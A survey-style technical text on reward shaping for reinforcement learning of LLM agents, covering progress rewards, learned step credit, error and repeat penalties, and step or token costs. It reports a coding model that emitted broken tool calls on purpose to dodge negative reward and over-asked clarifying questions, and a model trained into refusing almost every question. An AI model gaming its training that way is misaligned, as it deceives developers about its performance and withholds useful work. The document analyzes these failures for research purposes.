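On two long tasks, agents with this progress reward reached nearly 100% success, while the competing methods stayed below 15%. In one competing method, a language model wrote a reward for the whole task. Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue that progress on a short subtask is easier to express in code than progress on the whole task. Their agents also received a description of the current subtask, which could account for some of the difference. Without that description, they learned more slowly but still outperformed agents trained with the whole-task rewards written by the language model.

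The quality of the reward function depends on the information the language model has about the environment, but more information does not always help. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* removed the text descriptions of events from both the prompt and the data available to the reward function. In DoorKey, a puzzle with a key and a door, success fell by only 2.2 percentage points, which is within the noise, because the function could still measure progress from what the agent was carrying. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, success rose. The generated code suggests that event descriptions had led the model to write rules that were too specific. The experiment used five random seeds and generated new functions for each condition, so part of the difference may come from chance variation in the generated functions.

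### Learned estimates of each step's contribution

If nobody can list the subgoals, a model can try to learn from outcomes which steps matter. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, first let a fine-tuned agent attempt every training task ten times. They then train a second language model that reads the history and the next action and outputs one number, the action's contribution ĉₜ. The training makes the contributions in each rollout add up to its outcome R:

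ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_T ≈ R

For example, the five steps of a successful rollout might get 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The outcome fixes only the total, so five equal shares of 0.2 would fit this rollout just as well. The model can learn a better split only from many rollouts. If agents pick up the right object mostly in rollouts that succeed, that action gets a high number, but so does any action that tends to accompany success without causing it.

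Wang, Leong and colleagues tested whether it matters how the outcome is split among steps by training agents with other step rewards on ALFWorld. Equal shares of the outcome did not improve on terminal-only training, even though they add up to the correct total, and neither did random numbers between 0 and 1. Step values estimated from repeated rollouts came second to the learned contributions.

They train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network, the value network, to predict returns. The reward for each step is ĉₜ + 0.5gₜ, where ĉₜ is the step's contribution and gₜ is 1 if the environment can execute the action and 0 if it can't. Twenty executable but useless actions therefore earn 10, while the contributions in a successful rollout add up to about 1. Success rates rose despite this weakness.

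The method's advantage over terminal-only PPO grew with task length, and it completed 25% more tasks than PPO at 25 to 29 steps. It did worse than PPO on tasks of up to four steps. The fine-tuned agent already solved 73.1% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning, so the gain on long tasks probably came from better credit assignment.

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen language model as a critic to score each step. The agents answer questions that take up to four searches. After a rollout ends, the critic reads the whole rollout and the correct answer, then labels each search good or bad. A good search scores 1 divided by the number of good searches in the rollout, and a bad one scores 0. The update uses a weighted average of this score and the usual GRPO advantage.

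If a rollout has one good search, that search gets a score of 1, but if it has four, each gets 0.25. One good search among three bad ones therefore gets more credit than any search in a rollout where all four are good. The score is also never negative, so only the GRPO part can discourage a bad search.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments on 20 rollouts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the human judgments about 80% of the time. Labels that marked every search by whether the final answer was right matched least often. Hiding the correct answer from the critic lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter agent's average score on four question sets from 38.4 to 36.6.

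They conclude that a larger critic is better, but their results support this only for the smaller agent. With a 30-billion-parameter critic, the smaller agent's average rose from 34.3 to 36.5, while the 7-billion-parameter agent's average fell from 38.4 to 37.7. The 7-billion-parameter agent improved on three sets of questions, but its score on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, fell from 47.2 to 40.8.

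Learned scores can also favour steps that look coherent but lead to a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in mathematics by centring the scores separately for correct and incorrect solutions, so incorrect solutions gain nothing on average. Without this correction, the model wrote longer solutions and got fewer of them right.

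### How often to give a reward

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) varied the number of milestones while keeping the tasks the same. The agents played simple games in TextWorld, a text environment where the player moves between rooms and uses objects. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which has no value network and instead subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts of the same task from each rollout's total. The untrained model won 29% of the games.

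| Steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 (moderately dense) | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 (densest) | 58% | 55% |

With moderately dense rewards, PPO did no better than the untrained model, while RLOO achieved its best result. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to reward density because its estimates are unbiased. How the two methods use rewards offers a more specific explanation.

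PPO computes the advantage of a token from the prediction errors that follow it:

δ = reward + γV(next) − V(current)

V is the value network's prediction. The weight on later errors is multiplied by γλ for each token of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error 50 tokens later has about 8% of the weight of an immediate one. A reward at the end therefore has little direct effect on early actions, and PPO relies on the value network to predict it. Frequent rewards directly affect the actions that earned them. When rewards are moderately frequent, the network still has to predict rewards several steps away, and there are more of them to predict than when the only reward is for winning. Errors in those predictions could explain the poor result, though Wang and Ammanabrolu did not test this.

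In its usual form, RLOO uses only the total reward of each rollout. Milestones help by giving failed rollouts different totals depending on how far they got. Once there are enough milestones to do this, adding more makes little difference, which fits the two results of 55%.

The drop from 41% to 29% may also be partly chance. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested on 100 games, so each rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 12-point drop is less than twice that. The rise from 29% to 58% is too large to be explained by the small number of games, although training runs also vary and the table reports only one figure per setting. A designer who changes the algorithm should at least test the reward density again.

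Wang and Ammanabrolu also compared sources of reward on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 90 tasks and tested it on 25.

| Reward for the finished code | Result on test tasks |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4% |
| Pass or fail on the full test suite | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small reward model | 7.2% |
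| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

All of these rewards arrive at the end, so the comparison tests partial credit rather than rewards for milestones along the way. Pass-or-fail reward probably failed because too few groups were informative. The untrained model could have solved at most 4% of the tasks completely. If its success rate were 4% on every task, about 85% of the groups of four rollouts would contain no success.

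The 22% needs more caution because Wang and Ammanabrolu call these figures success rates but state elsewhere that for SWE-Gym they report the share of tests passed. That measure favours the agent trained on the same share, and an agent can raise it without completely fixing more bugs. This objection applies less to the gap between real and model-written tests, since both rewards count partial results. That gap suggests that the model-written tests often failed to check what the real ones checked.

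### Removing only the progress term

*BLPO* (2026) ablates the progress term in a method that assigns credit to each step partly by comparing it with other steps at a similar stage of the task. The table lists its result alongside those of equivalent tests on four methods described above.

| Method and test | With progress term | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLPO*, WebShop | 74.0% | 68.5% | 5.5 |
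| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, four sets of questions | 38.4 | 35.3 | 3.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 200 tasks | 15.5% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, 500 tasks | 25.8% | 23.8% | 2.0 |
| Wang, Leong and colleagues, ALFWorld | 79.1% | 77.6% | 1.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks | 44.2 | 43.9 | 0.3 |

The gain from rewarding intermediate answers was closest to zero in Jiang and colleagues' results. Ordinary GRPO scored 40.3, so nearly all of their improvement came from showing the model the subproblems rather than from rewarding the intermediate answers. Rewarding those answers without the unbroken-prefix rule was worse than not rewarding them.

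The 1.5-point difference on ALFWorld is only two of the 134 test tasks. But that comparison kept the reward for executable actions, which seems to provide some of the same benefit as the progress reward. Terminal-only PPO reached 73.9%, adding either reward alone raised this to 77.6%, and adding both raised it to 79.1%. When two rewards overlap, an ablation that removes only one will understate how much that reward can help on its own.

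Chen and colleagues' version without the progress reward penalized errors, including wrong answers, but gave no positive reward. On the 200 tasks, these penalties alone raised the fine-tuned model from 8.0% to 12.5%. Adding the progress reward raised it to 15.5%, so that reward accounts for less than half of the total gain. On the 500 tasks, the agent without the progress reward completed fewer tasks but verified a larger share of subgoals on average, 54.1% against 51.8%.

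A separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model compared the full reward, including penalties, with a terminal reward for the correct answer, using the same step-by-step update for both. On another 200 tasks, the model succeeded 60.0% of the time with the full reward and 53.5% with the terminal reward. The test favours the full reward because success required both a correct answer and supporting evidence. The full reward checked both, while the terminal reward checked only the answer.

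*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which an agent trained only on the overlap between its answer and the reference began to call tools excessively, and training collapsed by about step 600. The experiment removed all the auxiliary rewards at once, and the runs that remove them one at a time are not all complete, so it is unclear whether losing a progress reward caused the collapse.

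## Penalties for invalid and repeated actions

Mistakes are often easier to detect than progress. A program can detect that an agent's last command failed to run even when it can't measure whether the agent is closer to fixing a bug. Penalties can also account for much of the benefit of a shaped reward, as they did in one of Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | How a program detects it | Knowledge of the task |
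|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | The agent omits the tag that marks its action | The parser finds no valid action | None |
| Rejected action | It tries to take a potato it is not near | The environment returns an error | None |
| Repeat without effect | It opens the same empty drawer three times | The same action has already had the same reply | Some: whether a repeat could help |
| Undone progress | It overwrites a record it will need later | A measure of progress falls | A list of subgoals or a potential function |

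Parsers can be more or less strict about format. *T²PO* (2026) first checks for a complete reasoning segment and action segment. If that check fails, a looser parser looks for any action tag and extracts the action, but the agent still receives a fixed penalty for the bad format. If there is no action tag, the program stores a placeholder.

Rejected actions are easy to recognize in ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens." after every impossible action. Detecting lost progress requires the same task knowledge as a progress reward, and a reward for the change in progress, like Chen and colleagues', already penalizes lost progress. Xie and colleagues' penalty for out-of-order actions also requires task knowledge.

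A penalty for one kind of error may not reduce another. *My FAULT* (2026) tracked correctly formatted actions that changed nothing, which the format penalty shared by its training methods does not target. Under GRPO, these actions rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of all steps during training. When training also used penalties based on the model's diagnosis of its own errors, they fell from 3.0% to 1.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference is only suggestive.

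### The usual penalty for invalid actions

Many ALFWorld and WebShop experiments take their reward from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same state. In ALFWorld, the agent earns 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action. An agent whose actions were invalid at all 50 steps would lose 5, half the reward for success.

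Later papers keep the penalty of 0.1 but differ on what counts as invalid. *PGPO* (2026) penalizes invalid actions in general. *BLPO* applies the penalty only to malformed output, and records well-formed actions that the environment does not allow without penalizing them.

In a group with one success, the penalty is negligible next to the reward of 10. But when every rollout fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it did for the prediction reward described earlier. If one of eight failed rollouts contains a single invalid action, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Groups without a success therefore train the agent to produce valid actions as strongly as if the penalty were large. This is useful early in training, but it also reinforces whatever else the agent did in the other seven failed rollouts.

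Tests suggest that similar terms matter most when the model still makes many format errors. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained tool-using agents with and without a reward for correct format at each step. Without the reward, more than 20% of outputs still had format errors after 50 updates, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Adding it soon made errors rare and cut the average rollout time by about 27%.

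The effect was smaller in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which started reinforcement learning from a 35-billion-parameter model already trained on example rollouts. Removing the format penalty lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 52.2. Four scores fell, two of them by more than 8 points, and the other four rose.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from outside agent training. In a controlled comparison, it scored invalid output at either −1 or 0 when training models to write formal descriptions of processes. The penalty made no significant difference for a Llama model that rarely produced invalid output after supervised fine-tuning. For a Qwen model, removing the penalty lowered syntactic quality from 0.888 to 0.750, and the outputs converged on a template.

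Without a penalty, rejected actions may have no effect on an agent's reward. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trains an agent that decides whether to adapt a model's weights before answering a question. If the agent calls a skill that does not exist, the environment returns an error and changes nothing else, so the mistake alone would not lower the final score. Lu and Kankanhalli therefore subtract 0.075 for each rejected action, up to a total of 0.3, while a correct answer is worth 1. They kept the penalty small and capped it so that the agent would not avoid the adaptation tools altogether. The drawback of the cap is that rejected actions after the fourth add no further penalty.

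### A tool-error penalty on single steps

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty directly to the advantage of the step that caused the error. Their agents repair software, and each task is judged by whether the final code passes all the required tests.

The tool-error term is −0.5 when the agent takes an invalid action or when the reply contains a designated tool, command, session or execution error. A second term penalizes responses over 2,048 tokens by up to 0.5. The program adds the two terms, limits the sum to between −0.25 and 0.25, and adds the result to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in that step. A tool error therefore always lowers each of those tokens' advantages by 0.25, and excess length in the same step doesn't lower them further.

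The effect depends on how hard the task is. The advantage from the outcome is the reward minus a running estimate of the success rate on that task. If the agent usually succeeds 60% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.4, and a step with a tool error still gets 0.15. If it usually succeeds 90% of the time, a success has an advantage of only 0.1, so the step with the error gets −0.15. The update then discourages the faulty step even though the rollout succeeded. (Ruan and colleagues standardize the advantages afterwards, which changes these values.)

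Ruan and colleagues ran ablations that removed the length penalty, the tool-error penalty or both, for a 2-billion- and a 4-billion-parameter model. They present the results as curves of success on training tasks, with no separate figures for the penalties, and draw no conclusion about the tool-error term alone. They report that the full method outperformed their baselines later in training, but it differed from the baseline that also used Muon in its normalization, estimate of task success and clipping, as well as its penalties. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the tool-error penalty.

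### Penalizing repeats

An agent can get stuck repeating actions that are all valid. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes such repetition within each subgoal separately. The agent writes its own subgoals, such as "find the second toilet paper". When it judges a subgoal complete, the program condenses the steps into a short record to keep the history from growing too long.

Each step's score is the final outcome, 10 or 0, minus its own penalties, so a repeated action lowers only that step's score. A program subtracts 0.1 the third time the same action gets the same reply from the environment under one subgoal. The count restarts with each subgoal because an action useless at one stage may be necessary at another. The agent also loses 0.1 for missing tags, for a subgoal that names nothing present in the environment, and, in successful rollouts, for a subgoal that ended in a failed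 action.

The ablation removes all of these penalties together and trains on task success alone:

| Model and benchmark | With penalties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, ALFWorld | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| 3B, VirtualHome (household tasks) | 63.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B, ScienceWorld | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| 7B, VirtualHome | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 7B, ScienceWorld | 71.5% | 69.2% |

The penalties helped in all six comparisons, but the table does not show how much the repeat penalty contributed. Diao and colleagues also varied the repeat rule on ALFWorld and found that penalizing the first repeat instead of the second made success fluctuate more late in training. Process penalties of 0.2 led to faster early learning than 0.1 but less stability later, while 0.05 did slightly worse.

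Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, isolate a broader penalty. They subtract one fortieth of the success reward whenever the environment's reply matches any earlier reply in the same rollout, whatever the action was. In ALFWorld, the first impossible action gets no penalty because the reply "Nothing happens." is new. Every later impossible action is penalized, even if the agent has never tried it. The agent can therefore learn to check whether an action is possible, instead of only learning not to repeat it.

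Two 1.5-billion-parameter agents, identical except for the penalty, were trained with PPO for 100 updates. Each was then tested on 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated replies, familiar rooms | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode, familiar rooms | 9.87 | 4.65 |

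The gain of about 18 points in both sets of rooms is too large to be explained by the choice of test episodes, but luck in training could have contributed because each setting had only one training run. The penalized agent first saw a wider range of situations during training, and its success rate rose above the unpenalized agent's only after the first 50 updates.

The difference in impossible actions may mostly reflect how quickly the agents learn to avoid them. Dupty and colleagues also compared their fully trained agent with a GiGPO agent trained without the repeat penalty. In familiar rooms, both chose possible actions about 98% of the time, but the GiGPO agent still revisited more locations and succeeded in 89.1% of episodes, compared with 95.3% for the other agent. The two agents were also trained with different algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

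### When a repeat is useful

A programmer reruns the same test after changing code. Whether a penalty discourages this depends on what counts as a repeat. A rule that compares only actions penalizes every rerun, while one that also compares replies doesn't penalize a rerun if the result changes. But suppose an agent runs a test three times, editing the code between runs, and gets the same failure each time. Diao and colleagues' rule deducts 0.1 for the third run if the agent is still on the same subgoal, although each run tested different code. Dupty and colleagues' rule penalizes the second run as well.

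Dupty and colleagues correctly argue that exact matching never penalizes a new observation, but it can penalize a useful action that leads to a familiar one. An agent might pass a closed microwave while searching for a potato and return later to heat the potato. If the text is the same on both visits, the second visit is penalized even though the task requires it. A designer can avoid many of these penalties by resetting the count whenever the agent edits a file, moves an object or otherwise changes the environment, but the program must then detect which actions do so.

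Repeating a call can be right even when nothing has changed, if the tool failed only temporarily. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests agents with tools that return such errors. An agent trained on error-free tools failed 808 times, and 47% of those failures came from making no further tool call. The agent often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed. A penalty for repeated calls would probably make agents give up like this more often.

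Pointless retries are also common. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash, when planning one step at a time, repeated at least one call exactly in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks, often after a failed or empty result. A timeout and an empty search may both look like failures, but a retry is likely to fix only the timeout. The penalty should therefore depend on the type of error, which requires some knowledge of each tool.

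### Discarding rollouts that contain errors

A designer can leave a whole rollout out of training instead of penalizing the bad step in it. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. If a rollout contains a "void turn", a step with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, every token in the rollout is left out of the update.

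Their reason is that such steps usually follow text that the model gave very low probability. The update multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. When the advantage is negative, this ratio has no upper limit, so a token with a tiny old probability can cause a huge update. A failed rollout also lowers the probability of the good steps before the breakdown.

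| Training method | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard rollouts with void steps | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Stop at a void step but keep the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| No special treatment | 20.8 | 73.1 |

The scores are the best that a 7-billion-parameter model reached within 1,000 updates. Discarding rollouts with a void step clearly beat keeping them as ordinary failures, which penalizes all of their steps. Xue and colleagues did not test penalizing only the void step, so it is unclear whether discarding is better than that.

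Discarding examples with invalid actions can also let the agent avoid being scored. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on interactions with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to emit a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

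This can happen even though the update never sees the discarded examples, because each scored failure lowers the probability of the valid calls that led to it, and some of that probability can shift to broken calls. GRPO offers some protection if the program discards rollouts before it computes the group mean, because the advantages of the remaining rollouts then add up to zero and there is no overall push away from valid calls. Jackson and colleagues do not describe their update in enough detail to show whether Composer lacked this protection. If each user request produces only one attempt, there is no group to compare it with.

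### When doing nothing is free

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without making errors. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, but under this reward it was always advantageous to ask more of them. Without a change to the reward, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, but they do not give the new formula.

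Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze an extreme form of this problem in question answering. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average:

q − λ(1 − q)

The expected reward for answering is positive when q, the probability of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, an ideal model would answer only if it had at least an 82% chance of being right.

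Training can instead make the model refuse everything. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The same parameters influence whether the model answers either kind, so the large losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

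Once the model rarely answers, it is unlikely to recover. If it answers with probability p, the gradient for the decision to answer contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Training usually includes a term that draws the model back towards its starting version, but the same factor weakens that term's effect. The average reward rises from a negative value to 0, so the training curve looks like improvement.

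Che and colleagues confirmed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 questions that it could usually answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates and began to recover only after about 6,000 updates.

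GRPO distorts the penalty as well. If only one of eight attempts answers and the rest abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whatever the penalty λ. When answers are rare, the update therefore favours answering any question with more than a 50% chance of success, even if the designer chose λ = 4.5 to require an 82% chance. Discarding groups in which every attempt abstains does not help, because the average update per rollout stays the same.

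Their proposed repair removes the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and the reward is:

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system withholds low-confidence answers only once it is in use, after training. The weight α must be above 1. If α were 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but could earn 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

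With this reward, the share of questions the smaller model answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A simple classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that the model can reliably state its confidence in words. The questions were also short, and Che and colleagues chose mixtures on which answering every question loses on average.

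Agents can face the same incentive, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar command. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds in 4.1% of ALFWorld attempts, so with the usual reward it earns an average of 0.41 per attempt before penalties. Five invalid actions subtract 0.5. An agent that only looked around the room, using valid actions, would score higher, at 0. GiGPO still reached 86.7% success with this model and reward, probably because an agent can learn to use valid actions without giving up on the task. Larger penalties make this harder. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether.

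Requiring agents to attempt a task and report their confidence could work in a simulation, though Che and colleagues did not test it there. It is less suitable for live systems, because a bad edit or purchase can do damage before anyone sees the report.

A reward can also withhold credit for invalid calls instead of penalizing them. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trains a financial assistant with a correctness score that multiplies three parts: whether the tool names are valid, what share of the required tools the agent called, and how accurate the parameters were. One invalid name therefore makes the whole score 0. When Liu added the parts instead, the rate of tool errors rose from 15% to 22%, because good parameters could make up for a wrong tool. An agent trained with the multiplied score has less reason to avoid calling tools than one trained with penalties, since a failed call earns no correctness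 credit but doesn't make the score negative. However, Liu's reward also includes an efficiency score for using few calls, whether or not those calls are correct.

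## Costs per step, tool call and token

A step cost reduces the agent's reward for every action, including valid and useful ones. It is usually added because a tool call takes time and money, and its output stays in the context, where the model has to process it again at every later step. Many calls are also unnecessary. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 221 rollouts on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers with web searches, files and short programs. The model judged that the agent could have dropped a call or merged it with another in 83% of the rollouts, and that 68% of all calls were removable in this sense.

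The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount c for each of the T steps in a rollout. If success is worth V:

total reward = V × (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) − cT

A step cost favours shorter rollouts among both successes and failures. Among failures, this matters only if the agent can end a rollout itself. A failed ALFWorld rollout normally runs to the step limit, so the same total is deducted for every failure. In WebShop, the agent can end the rollout and avoid further deductions by buying the first product it sees.

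### When more steps are worth their cost

Suppose an agent can stop whenever it likes, and stopping adds nothing to its reward. It has already paid for its earlier steps, so only the later ones matter. If k more steps lead to success with probability p, they are worth taking when pV is greater than ck, or:

p > ck/V

Xie and colleagues use a cost of 0.01 per step. If success is worth 3, 15 more steps at that cost reduce the total reward by 0.15, so they are worth taking if the chance of success exceeds 5%. At a cost of 0.10 per step, they reduce it by 1.5, and the chance must exceed 50%.

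| Further steps needed | Break-even chance at a cost of 0.01 | Break-even chance at a cost of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| 15 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 100% |

These figures assume that the agent takes all k steps. If success is equally likely at each step and ends the rollout, an early success avoids the remaining costs, and the 50% threshold falls to about 40%.

The threshold depends on the difference between the rewards for succeeding and stopping. If success earns 1 and stopping without a solution earns −1, the difference is 2, so success is worth up to twice as many steps as it would be if stopping earned 0.

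A step cost, like an error penalty, can make giving up the better choice for an agent early in training. An agent that succeeds 4% of the time would do better to stop than to take 15 steps at 0.01 each, even if more training could raise its success rate to 80%.

### Discounting as an implicit cost

A discount factor below 1 also favours early success. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 at step T is worth 3 × 0.99^(T−1) at the start of the rollout. A third option, a success gate, applies the step cost only when the agent solves the task.

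| Rollout | Fixed cost of 0.01 | Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Cost of 0.01 with a success gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at step 10 | 2.90 | 2.74 | 2.90 |
| Success at step 40 | 2.60 | 2.03 | 2.60 |
| Failure, ends at step 5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, ends at step 50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting never makes the reward for a failure negative, so stopping is never better than an attempt that might work. Each extra step reduces the reward the agent can still expect by 1%, which is almost nothing for an agent with almost no chance of success.

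Discounting can still favour a fast, unreliable policy over a slow, reliable one. Suppose success earns a reward of 3 and failure earns 0. One policy takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, and another takes 50 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the average return is 1.64 for the fast policy and 1.47 for the slow one. Replacing discounting with a fixed cost of 0.01 per step reverses the order, giving 1.7 for the fast policy and 1.9 for the slow one.

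Discounting can also control how much credit a poor draft gets for the better versions that follow it, a purpose unrelated to speed. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) train a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model gets test results after each attempt and revises its program a fixed number of times, so it cannot finish early. Each attempt earns its own score plus the discounted scores of later attempts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, a program two revisions later counts for 16% of its score, and with γ = 0.8 for 64%. Over eight attempts, the sum with γ = 0.4 worked best.

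### What to charge for, and how steeply

A fixed step cost deducts the same amount for every step, even though some tasks need a hundred steps. Designers have tried several ways to reduce the penalty on longer tasks.

Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, charge only above a free allowance. Their agent plans how to make a molecule from chemicals that are for sale. It works backwards from the target and repeatedly asks a prediction model which reactions could produce a given molecule. A complete route earns 1 minus two costs, each of the form:

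cost = min(0.3, 0.02 × max(0, x − 20))

One cost depends on the number of calls to the prediction model, and the other on the depth of the route, measured in reaction steps. Twenty-eight calls cost 0.16, and 35 or more cost 0.3, so calls after the 35th add no further cost. The environment limits routes to 30 reaction steps, so the depth cost can never exceed 0.2. A complete route therefore earns at least 0.5, before small deductions for tool errors. An attempt that finds no complete route earns −1 regardless of its length, or −1.5 if the agent never made a valid tool call.

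Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent with a logarithmic cost. A successful rollout in which the model wrote n tokens earns:

1 if n ≤ N

1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Here N is the number of tokens allowed without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each doubling beyond N lowers the reward by about 0.69α. With α = 0.1, a successful rollout of 2N tokens earns 0.93 and one of 4N tokens earns 0.86. The token count includes reasoning, messages and tool calls but not tool outputs. Failures earn 0 at any length, and a correct solution that runs into a limit, such as the maximum context length, earns 0.5. Kim and colleagues discard groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, so length is never the only difference between the rollouts in a group.

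Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more general formula for its coding model:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x is a weighted sum of the number of steps, the number of tool calls, and the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and the final message. The settings k and q control the shape of the cost curve. With q = 0, the cost equals x, so each unit adds the same amount. As q approaches 1, the cost approaches ln(1 + kx)/k, a logarithmic cost much like the one in FrogNano. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, increasing x from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the cost, as does increasing it from 15 to 24. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort on an easy request, while a hard one may take hundreds of tool calls.

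| Cost | What it counts | Price of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Steps | Always c |
| Zhu, Gan and colleagues | Prediction calls or route depth, for complete routes | 0 up to 20, then 0.02, then 0 above the cap |
| Kim and colleagues | Tokens the model writes, in successful rollouts | 0 up to N, then about α/n |
| Cursor | Tokens, tool calls and steps | (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as x grows |

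The choice of unit affects what the agent learns. Cursor reports that its penalty taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel, which saves steps. FrogNano's cost counts only tokens, and its agent's parallel calls fell to 1.7%. In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the agent on rollouts from earlier checkpoints that still contained parallel calls. The average solution then took 36.6 steps instead of 53.5, and the success rate was 59.6% instead of 61.5%. The two coding agents differ in much more than their length costs, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

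### Scaling the reward for a correct answer

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTC, a method that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a coefficient that rises as the model makes fewer tool calls. Because the coefficient only scales that reward, a wrong answer earns nothing for saving calls.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, write out a coefficient of this type. Let m be the number of tool calls in a rollout and n* the smallest number in any correct rollout of the same group. If n* is above zero, the coefficient is:

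sin(πm / (m + n*))

The coefficient is 1 when a rollout's number of tool calls, m, equals n*, the fewest calls in any correct rollout in the group. It falls to 0.87 at twice as many calls and 0.71 at three times as many. If some correct rollout used no tools, n* is 0 and the coefficient is cos(πm / (2m + 5)), which is 0.90 for one call, 0.77 for two and 0.50 for five. If no rollout in the group was correct, the coefficient is 1 for all of them.

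Ye and colleagues object that n* comes from the agent's own rollouts, so the standard tightens as the rollouts get shorter. One lucky guess without tools also lowers the reward of every rollout in the group that looked the answer up. They set a budget B for each task before training instead. A judge model takes a known successful rollout, reduces it to its essential calls and counts them. A correct answer then earns:

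1 + 0.5 × tanh(g(1 − u))

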